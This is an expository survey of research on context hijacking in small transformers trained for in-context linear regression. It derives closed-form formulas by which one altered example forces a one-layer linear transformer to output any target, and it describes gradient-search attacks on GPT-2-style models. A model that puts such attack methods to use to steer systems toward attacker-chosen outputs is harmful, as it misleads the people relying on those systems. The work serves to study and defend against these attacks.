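# The theory of context hijacking in transformers trained for in-context regression and classification

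## The learning problem, the model and the attacker

In-context learning is the ability of a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models, to pick up a task from examples in its input. A user gives the model a few questions with their answers, followed by a new question, and the model answers it in the same manner. Its weights, the numbers set during training, do not change. Everything specific to the task comes from the examples, so a person who controls some of them has some control over the answer. Exploiting this weakness is usually called context hijacking.

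Since 2024 several groups have studied this weakness mathematically, in transformers small enough to analyze with exact formulas. These models take lists of numbers as input, rather than text, and predict either another number (regression) or one of two classes (classification). The right answer is therefore known, and the damage from an attack can be measured.

### One prompt, worked by hand

A prompt might contain two examples, the input (1, 1) with label 1 and the input (1, −1) with label 3. The model must predict the label of the final input, (2, 1), which is called the query.

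Suppose every label in the prompt is a weighted sum of the two coordinates, with the same two weights. The examples then give two equations, w₁ + w₂ = 1 and w₁ − w₂ = 3. The weights are 2 and −1, so the query's label is 2·2 − 1·1 = 3. The hidden vector w = (2, −1) is the task. Another prompt would have a different w, which the model would have to infer from that prompt's examples.

The standard setup generates such prompts at random. In *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024) draw a fresh w for each prompt from a d-dimensional Gaussian with independent coordinates, each with mean zero and variance one. They draw the inputs and the query from the same distribution and set each label to y = w·x, without noise. In their experiments, d is 20 and the training context length N is 40 examples per prompt.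 A test prompt may hold a different number of examples, M.

Training minimises the squared difference between the model's output and the correct answer w·x_query, averaged over a very large number of prompts. Each prompt uses a new w, so memorising any one w does not help. The model does well only if its fixed weights implement a general procedure for predicting the answer from the prompt's examples.

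Researchers use regression mostly because the best possible answers are known, as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. With noise-free labels and at least d independent examples, ordinary least squares recovers w exactly. With Gaussian noise, the best estimate is ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. Researchers can therefore compare a trained transformer with a known optimum to investigate which procedure it has learned, which strongly affects how it fails.

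### The linear transformer

The prompt enters the model as a matrix E. Each example fills one column, with the input on top and the label beneath it. The last column holds the query, with a 0 in the place of the missing label:

```
E =  [ x₁  x₂  …  x_M  x_query ]
     [ y₁  y₂  …  y_M     0    ]
```

For the small prompt above this gives

```
     [ 1   1   2 ]
E =  [ 1  −1   1 ]
     [ 1   3   0 ]
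```

An attention layer, the core component of a transformer, updates every column by comparing it with the others. The comparison yields a score for each pair of columns. In a standard transformer a function called softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the layer adds the resulting weighted average to the column. Linear self-attention leaves the softmax out and uses the raw scores. In the notation of Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, a single layer computes

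f(E) = E + W_PV E · (Eᵀ W_KQ E) / M

The matrix W_KQ determines how the layer compares columns, and W_PV determines what it copies from them. Each is a product of matrices that are separate in a standard attention layer. The model's prediction is the bottom-right entry of f(E), in the position where E has a 0.

Dropping the softmax removes the limit on how much weight one column can get, so doubling an input doubles its score. But it also makes the whole layer a polynomial in the entries of the prompt, so one can work out by hand how the layer changes during training.

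### What training produces

With d = 20 the two matrices have 882 entries between them. Only some of these affect the prediction, and of those many turn out to be zero. What survives training is a short formula:

ŷ = (1/M) Σ yᵢ xᵢᵀ W x_query

Here ŷ is the prediction, the sum runs over the M examples, and W is a single d × d matrix built from the surviving entries. The factor xᵢᵀ W x_query compares each example's input with the query. The model multiplies this factor by the example's label and averages the results over the examples.

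The same formula comes out of a much older procedure. Suppose one wanted to find w by gradient descent, starting from a guess v = 0 and improving it step by step. The error on the examples is

(1/2M) Σ (v·xᵢ − yᵢ)²

and at v = 0 its gradient is −(1/M) Σ yᵢxᵢ. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so after one step the guess is (1/M) Σ yᵢxᵢ times the step size. Replace the step size by a matrix W, which can stretch some directions more than others, and the step becomes a preconditioned one. Apply the new guess to the query and the result is the formula for ŷ (W being symmetric). So the trained layer makes its prediction by taking exactly one preconditioned gradient step from zero.

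Several groups established versions of this between late 2022 and 2023. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) constructed weights that make one linear attention layer perform a gradient step. They then trained a layer from scratch on 10-dimensional problems with ten examples each, and compared it with the hand-built one on 10,000 new tasks. The two layers made nearly identical predictions. After correcting for scale, they could average the two sets of weights without changing the loss. When they extended the inputs beyond the training range, the trained layer and the gradient step got worse together. They drew their inputs from a uniform distribution rather than a Gaussian one, but the learned procedure was the same.

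Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, proved that for Gaussian inputs one step of preconditioned gradient descent is a global minimum of the training loss, so no setting of the layer's weights does better. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) reaches a matching conclusion for its own version of the problem. These results left open whether training reaches the minimum, since the loss is not convex and an optimiser might get stuck elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues proved that it does for gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on infinitely many training prompts. Their proof requires a starting point where certain blocks of the matrices are zero and the rest are not too large. They leave other starting points to future work.

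Zhang and colleagues also give W explicitly. If the inputs have covariance Λ, then W is the inverse of

(1 + 1/N) Λ + (tr Λ / N) I

where tr Λ is the sum of the variances and I the identity matrix. For long training prompts this is close to Λ⁻¹, which undoes any stretching in the inputs. For identity covariance it reduces to

W = I / (1 + (d + 1)/N)

With d = 20 and N = 40, the denominator is 1 + 21/40 = 1.525, so W is about 0.66 times the identity. The trained model therefore shrinks the vector it computes from the examples by about a third.

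The shrinking limits the harm from a problem that a single gradient step cannot correct: forty random inputs cover 20 dimensions unevenly. But it also permanently limits accuracy. When M and N are both 40, the error formula in the same paper gives a mean squared error of about 34% of what one would get by always answering zero. Least squares, given the same 40 noise-free examples, would make no error. Adding more examples at test time can lower the figure only to about 12%, because W remains tuned to prompts of 40 examples.

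In the small prompt, the average of yᵢxᵢ is (1·(1, 1) + 3·(1, −1))/2 = (2, −1). This happens to equal w because the two inputs are perpendicular and each has the required length, √2. A model trained on two-dimensional prompts with two examples has W = 0.4 I and outputs 1.2, where the correct answer is 3. A model trained on prompts with 40 examples has W = 0.93 I and outputs 2.79.

Doubling both example inputs also doubles their labels. The hidden w and the query are unchanged, so the answer is still 3. But each product yᵢxᵢ is four times larger, and the second model outputs 11.2. Zhang and colleagues found more generally that the one-layer model handles new kinds of labels and unusual queries, but fails when the context inputs follow a different distribution from the one in training. The formula includes every example in the average at full size, however unusual it is.

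### Several layers, several steps

A stack of linear attention layers can carry out several gradient steps, one per layer. With suitable weights, the first layer writes a prediction into the query's slot in the label row of the matrix. It also subtracts from every example's label the part that the first step accounts for, which leaves the errors in the row. Each later layer takes a gradient step on the remaining errors and adds the result to the prediction.

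With W = 0.4 I in every layer, the prediction for the small prompt is 1.2 after one layer, 1.92 after two and 2.35 after three. Each layer shrinks the gap to the correct answer by 40%.

That describes what a deep linear transformer can do with the right weights. Whether training finds those weights is a separate question, and much of the theory of hijacking depends on this distinction. The results on what the right weights can do are general. Ahn and colleagues prove that L layers can perform L steps of preconditioned gradient descent starting from zero. *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends this to any starting guess, so a model can begin from something it memorised in training.

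The guarantees about what training finds weaken quickly as depth increases. For one layer, the full result above applies. For two layers, Ahn and colleagues identify a global minimum, but only among models in which they have set most entries to zero and required the rest to be symmetric. Beyond two layers, they show that the gradient of the loss comes arbitrarily close to zero within a certain family of preconditioned methods, but this can also happen at flat spots that are not minima. In their experiments, three-layer models did converge to that family with a loss near zero. This is encouraging, but the experiments covered only five-dimensional problems.

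Even when a transformer can provably run plain gradient descent, training may lead it to a different algorithm. Von Oswald and colleagues trained linear transformers with two and five layers, and these generally did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer. Their behaviour matched GD++, a modified method in which each layer also transforms the inputs so that the next step works better.

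To assess a claim about the robustness of deep models, we need to check where the weights come from. Li and colleagues calculate the best starting guess and step size for L steps of gradient descent, then assume that the trained transformer has them. Their experiments on trained models support this assumption, but they do not prove that training leads to these values. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) treats the existence of suitable weights and the outcome of training separately. One theorem shows only that suitable weights exist. Others concern what minimising the training loss produces, and include a proof of convergence under gradient flow for two layers.

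### Four attackers

The phrase "context hijacking" has two meanings in this literature. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs dream of elephants (when told not to)?*, used it for distracting a model with true statements. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris", but completes it with "Chicago" when the true sentence "The Eiffel Tower is not in Chicago" comes first. Li and colleagues adopt this meaning and formulate it as a classification problem.

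Anwar and colleagues study a different problem, which they call hijacking attacks, in which an adversary overwrites examples with any values that serve its purpose, true or false. Kumano uses "context hijacking" for both this and distraction with correctly labeled examples. This report calls the first a hijacking attack and the second true-example hijacking.

Hijacking also differs from jailbreaking. A jailbreak succeeds if it gets any unsafe response past the model's safeguards, whereas a hijacking attack succeeds only if the model gives the specific output the attacker chose, which may be harmless.

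The theoretical papers use four different adversaries. Anwar and colleagues let the adversary replace up to k examples with any values. Changing only the input x is a feature attack, changing only the label y is a label attack, and changing both is a joint attack.

Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, object that this gives the attacker too much freedom. Real adversarial prompts consist of words or characters from a finite vocabulary, so an attacker cannot insert arbitrarily large numbers. Their attacker can change only a suffix, which is a run of extra examples at the end of the context. It may move each input in the suffix by a distance of at most ε, but it cannot change the labels.

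The adversary in Li and colleagues fills the context with copies of one correctly labeled example, which lies very close to the query but just across the boundary between the two classes, and so has the opposite label. Kumano's adversary leaves the examples unchanged and slightly alters the query, as in the classic attacks on image classifiers.

| Attacker | Knows | May change | Aims for |
|---|---|---|---|
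| Unlimited change to k examples (Anwar and colleagues) | The model's weights, the other examples, the query | Input, label or both in up to k examples, to any values | One particular output |
| Bounded change to the last examples (Fu and colleagues) | The model's weights, the whole prompt, the correct answer | The inputs of the suffix examples, each by at most ε | The largest possible squared error |
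| True but misleading examples (Li and colleagues) | The query and the true rule that separates the classes | The whole context, but every label must be correct | The wrong class |
| Perturbed query, clean examples (Kumano) | The model's weights, the examples, the correct class | The query only, by at most ε√d | The wrong class |

The attackers need to know different things, as the column on knowledge shows. To force a chosen output from a one-layer model, the unlimited attacker needs the weights but not the true w. The attacker with true examples doesn't use the weights, but it must know where the real boundary lies to place its example there. An outsider without access to the weights could therefore mount this third attack in principle, while the other three, as defined, require inside knowledge of the model.

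Attackers' aims also differ, so a result for one aim may not apply to another. Pushing a prediction far from the truth is easier than pushing it to an exact value, so a model that is safe from targeted attacks may still be vulnerable to untargeted ones. Similarly, a defence against small changes to many examples may not hold against a huge change to one example. Bounded attacks also differ in what they perturb. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) keeps the same regression setup but models perturbations in the embedding space, the vectors a language model converts words into, instead of changes to the words themselves.

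The unlimited attacker is the least realistic of the four and the easiest to analyse. It needs only k = 1 against the one-layer formula.

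## How one altered example sets the output of a one-layer linear transformer

The earlier prompt has the examples (1, 1), labeled 1, and (1, −1), labeled 3, and the query (2, 1). A one-layer linear transformer trained on prompts of 40 examples outputs 2.79, close to the correct answer of 3. Suppose an attacker wants the output to be 100 and can change only the second label. The two inputs have dot products 3 and 1 with the query, so a second label of y gives the output 0.93 · (1·3 + y·1)/2, which equals 100 when y is 212. An attacker who must leave the label at 3 can change the second input to (28.3, 14.1) instead, which also gives 100.

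Anwar and colleagues prove that an attacker can do this to almost any prompt. Their Theorem 4.1 concerns a one-layer linear transformer that learns by gradient flow from the starting point Zhang and colleagues use. Training may stop at any time t or run forever. The prompt has M examples and a query from the standard Gaussian, and the attacker's target y_bad may be any number at all. The theorem has two parts:

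- **Label.** Draw an input x_adv from the same Gaussian as the ordinary inputs. With probability 1 there is a label y_adv such that replacing any one example with (x_adv, y_adv) makes the output exactly y_bad.
- **Feature.** Fix any label y_adv other than zero. With probability 1 there is an input x_adv such that the same replacement makes the output exactly y_bad.

So one half of the altered example can always look ordinary.

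### The derivation

The proof is short. The trained layer predicts ŷ = (1/M) Σ yᵢ xᵢᵀ W x_query. Write v for the vector W x_query, which depends only on the weights and the query, and let the attacker replace the first example. The sum then splits in two:

ŷ = (1/M) y_adv (x_adv·v) + r, where r = (1/M) Σ_{i≥2} yᵢ (xᵢ·v)

The number r is the contribution of the untouched examples, and an attacker who can see them can calculate it. Setting ŷ equal to y_bad and rearranging gives

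y_adv (x_adv·v) = M (y_bad − r)

This is a single equation, and the attacker has d + 1 numbers to satisfy it with. If x_adv is fixed, dividing gives the label attack:

y_adv = M (y_bad − r) / (x_adv·v)

If y_adv is fixed, an input that points along v solves the equation:

x_adv = [M (y_bad − r) / (y_adv ‖v‖²)] v

Taking the dot product of x_adv with v confirms that x_adv is a solution. It is the shortest one, but there are others, because adding to it any vector perpendicular to v leaves the output unchanged.

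The qualifier "with probability 1" excludes cases that would involve division by zero. The feature attack fails only if v = 0, which requires W to map the query to zero. If W is not the zero matrix, the vectors it maps to zero form a subspace of fewer than d dimensions, and a Gaussian query lies in that subspace with probability zero. The label attack also fails if x_adv is perpendicular to v, which again has probability zero.

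The position of the altered example makes no difference, because the model has no positional encoding and the order of terms doesn't change a sum. Which example the attacker replaces matters only because it changes r. An attacker who adds an example instead of replacing one solves the same kind of equation, with every original example in r and M + 1 in place of M.

### Why the attack works at every stage of training

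The derivation relies on two facts about the weights. The first is that they make the prediction depend on the altered example only through the product of its input and label. With arbitrary weights, a linear attention layer also produces terms in y_adv² and terms quadratic in x_adv, so the attacker would have to solve a quadratic equation, which may have no real solution for some targets.

Two blocks of weights generate the extra terms. Both start at zero, and Zhang and colleagues show that they remain zero during training. This is because the gradient on each block is an average over tasks of a quantity proportional to the hidden vector w, and w averages to zero.

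The second fact is that W never reaches zero during training if the initial weights are small enough. This matters because a layer with W = 0 outputs zero for every prompt, so nobody can hijack it. In the training setup, W is the product of a single number and a matrix. With small enough initial weights, the model starts with a lower loss than it would get by always outputting zero. Gradient flow never increases the loss, so the single number can't reach zero. The matrix can't either, because its overall size stays equal to that number throughout training. For d = 20 and training prompts of 40 examples, "small enough" means an initial scale below about 0.54.

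*One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* shows, for its own version of the problem, that every global minimum of the loss implements one gradient step with a positive step size. Any training run that reaches one therefore ends at a model with this weakness, wherever it starts. The model's behavior earlier in training is unproven for other starting points.

Gradient flow on infinitely many prompts is an idealisation, so Anwar and colleagues also tested the two formulas on layers trained in the ordinary way, for two million steps on batches of 1,024 prompts. The outputs matched the targets almost exactly, whether the targets were near the correct answer or far from it.

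### How large the altered example must be

The theorem sets no limit on the size of the altered example. For example, let d = 20, M = 40 and W = 0.656 I, the weights learned from training on 40 examples. Suppose the attacker wants to shift the output by 5 from r, the contribution of the other 39 examples. Correct answers are typically about √20 ≈ 4.5 in size, so this shift is slightly larger than a typical answer.

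The attacker's equation becomes

y_adv (x_adv·x_query) = 40 · 5 / 0.656 ≈ 305

In an ordinary example, the label and the dot product of the input with the query each have a typical size of √20, so their product is around 20. The altered example needs about 15 times the influence of an ordinary one.

In a label attack on a random input, the whole factor of 15 comes from the label, which must be about 68. A feature attack gets part of that factor by changing the input's direction. In 20 dimensions, a random input is nearly perpendicular to the query, and aligning it with the query raises their dot product from about √20 to 20 without changing the input's length. That supplies a factor of 4.5, so the input only needs to be 3.4 times longer. By the same reasoning, in d dimensions a label attack must scale the label by √d times as much as a feature attack scales the input's length. A joint attack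 can split the remaining factor of 3.4 evenly between the input and the label.

| Example | Length of input | Size of label |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Label attack, random input | 4.5 | 68 (15 times normal) |
| Feature attack, input along the query | 15.2 (3.4 times normal) | 4.5 |
| Joint attack, split evenly | 8.3 (1.8 times normal) | 8.3 (1.8 times normal) |

These values are typical, but the label required for the label attack varies widely because its formula divides by x_adv·v, which is often close to zero for a random input. In half of all cases, the required label is more than about 23 times the normal size, and the average required size is infinite.

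An attacker who can choose which example to alter needs a much smaller change. Among 40 examples, the largest label is usually around 2.4 times the normal size. A feature attack on that example needs an input only about 1.4 times the normal length. Perhaps one ordinary prompt in five contains an input that long, so checking input lengths would not reliably catch the attack. An attacker who changes only a label can choose the example whose input has the largest dot product with the query, which reduces the label needed from 15 times the normal size to about 6.

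### Capping the size of the examples

Now suppose something limits the examples: no input is longer than B and no label is larger than C. The dot product of an input with v is then at most B‖v‖, so one example contributes at most BC‖v‖/M to the output. Replacing an example takes one such contribution away and puts another in its place. So if an attacker alters k examples,

change in output ≤ 2 (k/M) · B C ‖W x_query‖

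If the size of an altered example is capped, how far the attacker can shift the prediction depends on the proportion of the context it controls. This follows directly from the prediction formula and is not a published theorem. If the attacker controls one example in 400, and the model was trained on prompts with 400 examples, a feature attack that shifts the prediction by 5 needs an input vector about 24 times the normal length, instead of 3.4 times. Anwar and colleagues measured a similar pattern in GPT-2-style transformers, where longer contexts helped against a fixed number of altered examples but not against a fixed proportion.

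The cap protects less when the attacker controls several examples. With B and C both at the ordinary value of 4.5, an example whose input points along the query contributes about 1.5, so four of them are enough to move the output 5 away from what the other 36 produce. Each of the four has an input of normal length and a label of normal size; only their shared direction is unusual.

Any cap would have to come from outside the linear transformer, for instance from the finite vocabulary that Fu and colleagues point to.

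### Least squares has the same weakness

One might suspect that the trouble lies in taking only a single gradient step. But ordinary least squares, which recovers w exactly from clean examples, is also easy to hijack. Its prediction is

ŷ = Σ aᵢ yᵢ, where aᵢ = x_queryᵀ (Σ xⱼxⱼᵀ)⁻¹ xᵢ

The coefficients aᵢ depend only on the inputs and the query. Changing one label by some amount therefore changes the prediction by aᵢ times that amount, and a large enough change can move the prediction to any target. Anwar and colleagues note that both methods are linear in the labels and that neither can detect and remove an outlier.

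Least squares is more sensitive to a false label than the linear transformer is. With 40 examples in 20 dimensions, the typical coefficient on a label is about 0.16 for least squares and 0.07 for the transformer. Shifting the prediction by 5 therefore requires changing a label by 31 for least squares and by 68 for the transformer. The transformer's shrinkage makes it less accurate on clean prompts but gives it some protection against false labels.

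If the attacker makes one input enormous but leaves its label ordinary, least squares sets the weight in that input's direction to nearly zero, because a weight far from zero would produce a huge error on that example. Lengthening the input further changes almost nothing. The attacker can choose which direction loses its weight, but in the setting above this moves the prediction by roughly 15 at most. The linear transformer has no such limit, because its output keeps growing in proportion to the length of the altered input.

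When Anwar and colleagues attacked least squares by adjusting one example through gradient descent, label attacks did much worse than feature attacks. The search procedure probably explains this apparent conflict with the algebra. They used 1,000 steps with a step size of 0.01, and with those settings gradient descent on one typical label closes less than half of the distance to the target. Calculating the label directly would reach the target immediately.

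### What robust regression does differently

Statisticians have long known how to deal with a single label that is far off. In his 1805 work on least squares, Legendre recommended rejecting the equations with inadmissibly large errors and solving again with the rest. *Robust Regression via Hard Thresholding* (Bhatia, Jain and Kar, 2015) turns this advice into an algorithm with a guarantee. The algorithm fits w to the examples, keeps only those with the smallest errors and fits again, repeating until the fit is good.

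On the label attack above, the first least-squares fit has an error of about 34 on the altered example and about 5 on a typical unaltered one, so the algorithm discards the altered example. The remaining 39 examples determine w exactly.

Bhatia and colleagues prove exact recovery even when the adversary sees all the data and the true w before choosing which labels to corrupt. For Gaussian inputs, the proof requires that fewer than one label in 65 is corrupt and that there are enough examples relative to the dimension. One altered label in 40 is above that threshold, although the method tolerated far more corruption in their experiments. No method can succeed when half the labels are corrupt, because the adversary can relabel half of the examples to fit a different vector, and there is then no way to tell from the data which half is genuine.

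The guarantee covers only corrupted labels, and this kind of check can miss an altered input. When the feature attack makes an input 3.4 times longer and points it along the query, the altered example pulls the least-squares fit so close to it that its error is smaller than the errors on some clean examples. A first round of thresholding would then probably discard a clean example and keep the altered one.

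Robustness guarantees also depend on what the adversary knows. *Adaptive Hard Thresholding for Near-optimal Consistent Robust Regression* (Suggala, Bhatia and colleagues, 2019) shows that accurate estimates are possible even when almost all of the labels are corrupt, but only if the adversary chooses the corruptions without seeing the data. This result does not apply to the hijacker in Theorem 4.1, who calculates the altered example from the rest of the prompt.

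A second family of methods changes the loss instead of discarding examples. The Huber loss squares small errors but grows only linearly for large ones, which limits how much any one label can affect the fit. *Online and Distribution-Free Robustness* (Chen, Koehler and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier work showing that such losses are close to optimal when the inputs and the noise are Gaussian and only labels are corrupt. But Chen, Koehler and colleagues prove that no convex loss, including the Huber loss, does as well on arbitrary inputs. Minimizing a convex loss can make predictions less accurate on a rare kind of input in order to fit corrupt labels on a common kind.

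Their own algorithm alternates between least squares and reweighting the examples. Its only requirement on the inputs is a limit on their length, but it can fail when more than a third of the labels are corrupt. When the proportion is between a third and a half, they instead solve a convex relaxation of the same problem, called a sum-of-squares relaxation. Both methods require the corrupted labels to be at random positions.

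If the adversary can also alter inputs, some assumption about the data is necessary. Chen and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in which 99% of the inputs are 0, 1% are 1, and w is either R or −R. Only the inputs of 1 carry information about w, since an input of 0 has the label 0 either way. An adversary can change a few of the 0 inputs to 1 and give them labels with the wrong sign, leaving equal evidence for both values of w. Methods that handle corrupt inputs avoid this case by assuming that the clean inputs are well spread out, as Gaussian inputs are. Some filter out suspicious inputs and then apply a method such as Huber regression to the rest.

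Of these methods, the algorithm in *Robust Estimation via Robust Gradient Estimation* (Prasad, Suggala and colleagues, 2018) is the most similar to the linear transformer. It also runs gradient descent, where the gradient is the mean of one vector per example. Because a single extreme vector can move an ordinary mean arbitrarily far, the algorithm uses a robust estimate of the mean instead. The paper proves guarantees for data in which a small fraction of whole examples, both inputs and labels, come from an arbitrary distribution.

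For the first step from zero, the vector for each example is yᵢxᵢ, up to sign, and the linear transformer averages these vectors. In the worked case, their typical length is 20, but a single altered example must have a vector at least 68 long to produce a shift of 5, so a robust mean could detect it. A single linear layer can't replace the average with a robust mean, because for any W, each label's contribution to the output is proportional to the label, however large the label is.

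### What the attacker has to know

The attack formulas use the weights, the other examples and the query. Of these, the weights are the easiest to work out without direct access. After training, W depends only on the dimension, the length of the training prompts and the spread of the inputs, so an attacker who knows the training setup can calculate it. Small errors in W have little effect on the attack. For example, an attacker who overestimates W by 10% gets an output 9% short of the target.

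An attacker who can't see the other examples doesn't know r. If the attacker assumes r is zero, the output misses the target by r, which is typically about 3.6 in the worked setting. This error hardly matters for a target of 1,000, but it largely defeats the purpose of a targeted attack when the target is 5.

The query seems indispensable, since the feature attack has to point along it. But the prediction formula allows a stronger attack that doesn't use the query at all, though Anwar and colleagues do not state it as a theorem. The model answers every query from the average of the vectors yᵢxᵢ. An attacker can set this average to any vector u by choosing

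y_adv x_adv = M u − Σ_{i≥2} yᵢxᵢ

If u is W⁻¹w′, the one altered example makes the model answer every later query as though the hidden vector were w′. This takes a larger alteration than hijacking a single query does. With a label of normal size, the input has to be about 17 times its normal length. It also requires control of the input, because changing the label alone can only move the average along one fixed line.

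An attacker targeting one query may want to leave the outputs for other queries unchanged, in case somebody checks them. A feature attack does this better than a label attack on a random input. A feature attack that shifts the output for the target query by 5 shifts the output for an unrelated query by only about 1, whereas the label attack shifts unrelated outputs by about 5 too, either up or down.

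These calculations assume that the model applies the same formula to an input of length 15, or a label of 68, as it does to ordinary values. A single linear attention layer always does, because its output is a polynomial in the prompt. A transformer with softmax and feed-forward layers may not do so outside its training range. When Anwar and colleagues used the two formulas to attack GPT-2-style models, the predictions became badly wrong but did not match the attacker's target.

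## Attacks on trained GPT-2-style transformers and what they reveal

The attack formulas work because a one-layer linear transformer computes a single short sum. Standard transformers stack many layers of softmax attention and feed-forward networks, and no comparable formula describes what they compute after training. Anwar and colleagues therefore used numerical search to find attacks on them.

### The models and the search

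They trained models with the GPT-2 architecture from scratch on the same regression task, with 20-dimensional inputs and 40 examples per prompt. The default model has eight layers and 6.4 million parameters, and the others have between two and 16 layers. Each model trained on 32 million prompts. The inputs started with five dimensions and gained one every 5,000 training steps until they reached 20.

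Unlike the linear transformer, GPT-2-style transformers use two columns for each example, one for the input and one for the label, and each column can draw only on the columns before it. They also learn a vector for each position, so they may treat the same example differently depending on its position. The attack picks the positions of the altered examples at random.

The attacker's target is

y_bad = (1 − α) w·x_query + α w⊥·x_query

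Here w is the prompt's true weight vector and w⊥ is a random vector perpendicular to it. The target is the correct answer at α = 0, the answer to an unrelated task at α = 1, and a mix of the two in between. Anwar and colleagues give the length of w⊥ as d = 20, but they also treat α = 1 as equivalent to drawing a fresh Gaussian vector, whose length would be about √20. If the shorter length is right, the target at α = 1 is no larger than an ordinary answer.

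The attacker finds the altered examples by setting the chosen inputs or labels to zero, then adjusting them by gradient descent to bring the model's output closer to the target. The model's weights stay fixed. The search takes 100 steps, with a step size of 1 for inputs and 100 for labels. Anwar and colleagues chose these step sizes because they worked best within 100 steps.

The targeted attack error is the mean squared distance between the model's output and y_bad, and the ground-truth error is the same distance measured from the correct answer. The targeted error is low when the attack works. An attack that only confuses the model raises the ground-truth error without bringing the targeted error near zero.

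The targeted error should be compared with a baseline, because a small α puts the target close to the correct answer. With the shorter w⊥, a model that ignored the attack and answered correctly would have a targeted error of 40α². That is 40 at α = 1 but 0.4 at α = 0.1, so a low targeted error is much stronger evidence that the attack worked at α = 1.

### One altered input is enough, but one altered label usually is not

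Anwar and colleagues averaged their results over 1,000 prompts and three models trained from different random seeds. At α = 1, changing the input of a single example brought the eight-layer model's output very close to the target. Label attacks generally had to change several examples to reach a low targeted error. Joint attacks behaved like feature attacks but were slightly more effective, most noticeably when the attacker controlled only one example. The pattern was similar at α = 0.5 and α = 0.1, and adding layers did not consistently protect the model.

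Label attacks also need a larger change than feature attacks in the linear model, by a factor of √20 ≈ 4.5. But changing one label is still enough to hijack that model, so this gap alone doesn't explain why single-label attacks tend to fail on GPT-2-style models.

A slow search is unlikely to be the explanation either, although it was a likely one for label attacks on least squares. In the linear transformer, the same search on a single prompt with a step size of 100 would remove more than 90% of the distance to the target in one step for a typical label.

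A more likely reason is layer normalization, which the linear transformer lacks. Each column in these models holds 256 numbers. In the standard GPT-2 design, the model shifts and rescales these numbers to have mean zero and variance one before every attention and feed-forward block, and again before computing the output.

A label enters its column as a multiple of a fixed vector. Once that multiple dominates the column, rescaling cancels any further increase, so the other columns receive almost the same information whether the label is 1,000 or 10,000. A label that large also makes the rest of its column negligible, including anything that earlier layers copied there from the matching input. Changing a single label can therefore move the output only within a limited range, which may not include the target. An attacker who alters an input instead can adjust 20 numbers, and so can change the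 input's direction as well as its size.

The same reasoning rules out a full version of Theorem 4.1 for these models. The output is a fixed weighted sum of 256 rescaled numbers, plus a constant, so no prompt can push it above a certain value. This limit follows from the architecture, but Anwar and colleagues don't test whether it explains why label attacks are weak.

### Longer contexts

Anwar and colleagues trained eight-layer models on prompts of different lengths and attacked each model at its training length. Longer contexts made the models more robust when the attacker controlled a fixed number of examples, but robustness stayed about the same when the attacker controlled a fixed proportion of them.

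The k/M bound for the linear transformer predicts much the same pattern if something limits the size of each example. The prediction can be made more precise, because the matrix W also depends on the training length. For a linear transformer trained and tested on N examples, shifting the output by s requires the altered example's label, times the dot product of its input with the query, to equal (N + d + 1)s. Several altered examples can share this total. For a shift of 5 in 20 dimensions, each altered example needs the following product, which is around 20 in an ordinary example:

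| Context length | One example altered | 10% of examples altered |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 305 | 76 |
| 80 | 505 | 63 |
| 160 | 905 | 57 |

With one altered example, the required product roughly triples as the context grows from 40 to 160. With 10% altered, it falls slightly.

The GPT-2-style models became harder to attack even though nothing limited the size of the altered examples. This suggests that the models themselves limit the influence of one example, as layer normalization would. Softmax probably contributes too, since its weights must add up to one across all columns.

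A longer context therefore helps only if the attacker can't add examples at the same rate. If an attacker wrote a tenth of a shared collection of examples, about a tenth of any larger sample from it will still be the attacker's.

### Do these models run gradient descent or least squares?

An attack can also test how a model works. If two procedures give the same answer on every prompt, an altered example that hijacks one also hijacks the other, so when an attack fails to transfer, the procedures must give different answers on at least one prompt.

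Attacks computed from the formulas for the linear transformer made GPT-2-style models less accurate, but did not make them predict the attacker's target value at any depth tested. Anwar and colleagues conclude that GPT-2-style models do not perform one step of gradient descent.

The conclusion is right, though accuracy on clean prompts supports it more directly. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), which introduced this training setup, reports an error of 0.0006 for a GPT-2-style model given 40 examples, on a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1. The one-layer linear transformer's error on the same scale is about 0.34, so one gradient step with a fixed matrix could not come close to the GPT-2-style model's accuracy. The transfer test also provides little evidence about models that take many gradient steps, because the formulas assume exactly one.

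Least squares is a more serious candidate. On clean prompts, the model in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* performed about as well as least squares for every number of examples tested. To test whether this agreement holds under attack, Anwar and colleagues altered examples to hijack either the transformer or least squares, then measured how much their predictions differed on the altered prompts. They changed three inputs in feature attacks and seven labels in label attacks.

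The two methods' predictions moved further apart as α increased. In feature attacks, they stayed closer when the altered inputs came from attacking least squares than when they came from attacking a transformer. Anwar and colleagues infer that transformers have weaknesses that least squares lacks. For label attacks, this difference appeared only in the models with 12 and 16 layers.

Some of the asymmetry may come from the search settings. The feature attack on transformers used steps 100 times larger than the attack on least squares did, though only a tenth as many, so it may have produced more extreme inputs. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the step sizes for label attacks differed by a factor of 10,000 and most models showed no asymmetry under those attacks.

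*Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) offers a rival account, based on the same task and training setup but with 12 layers instead of eight. It argues that the layers work like steps of iterative Newton, a method that approaches the least-squares answer much faster than gradient descent.

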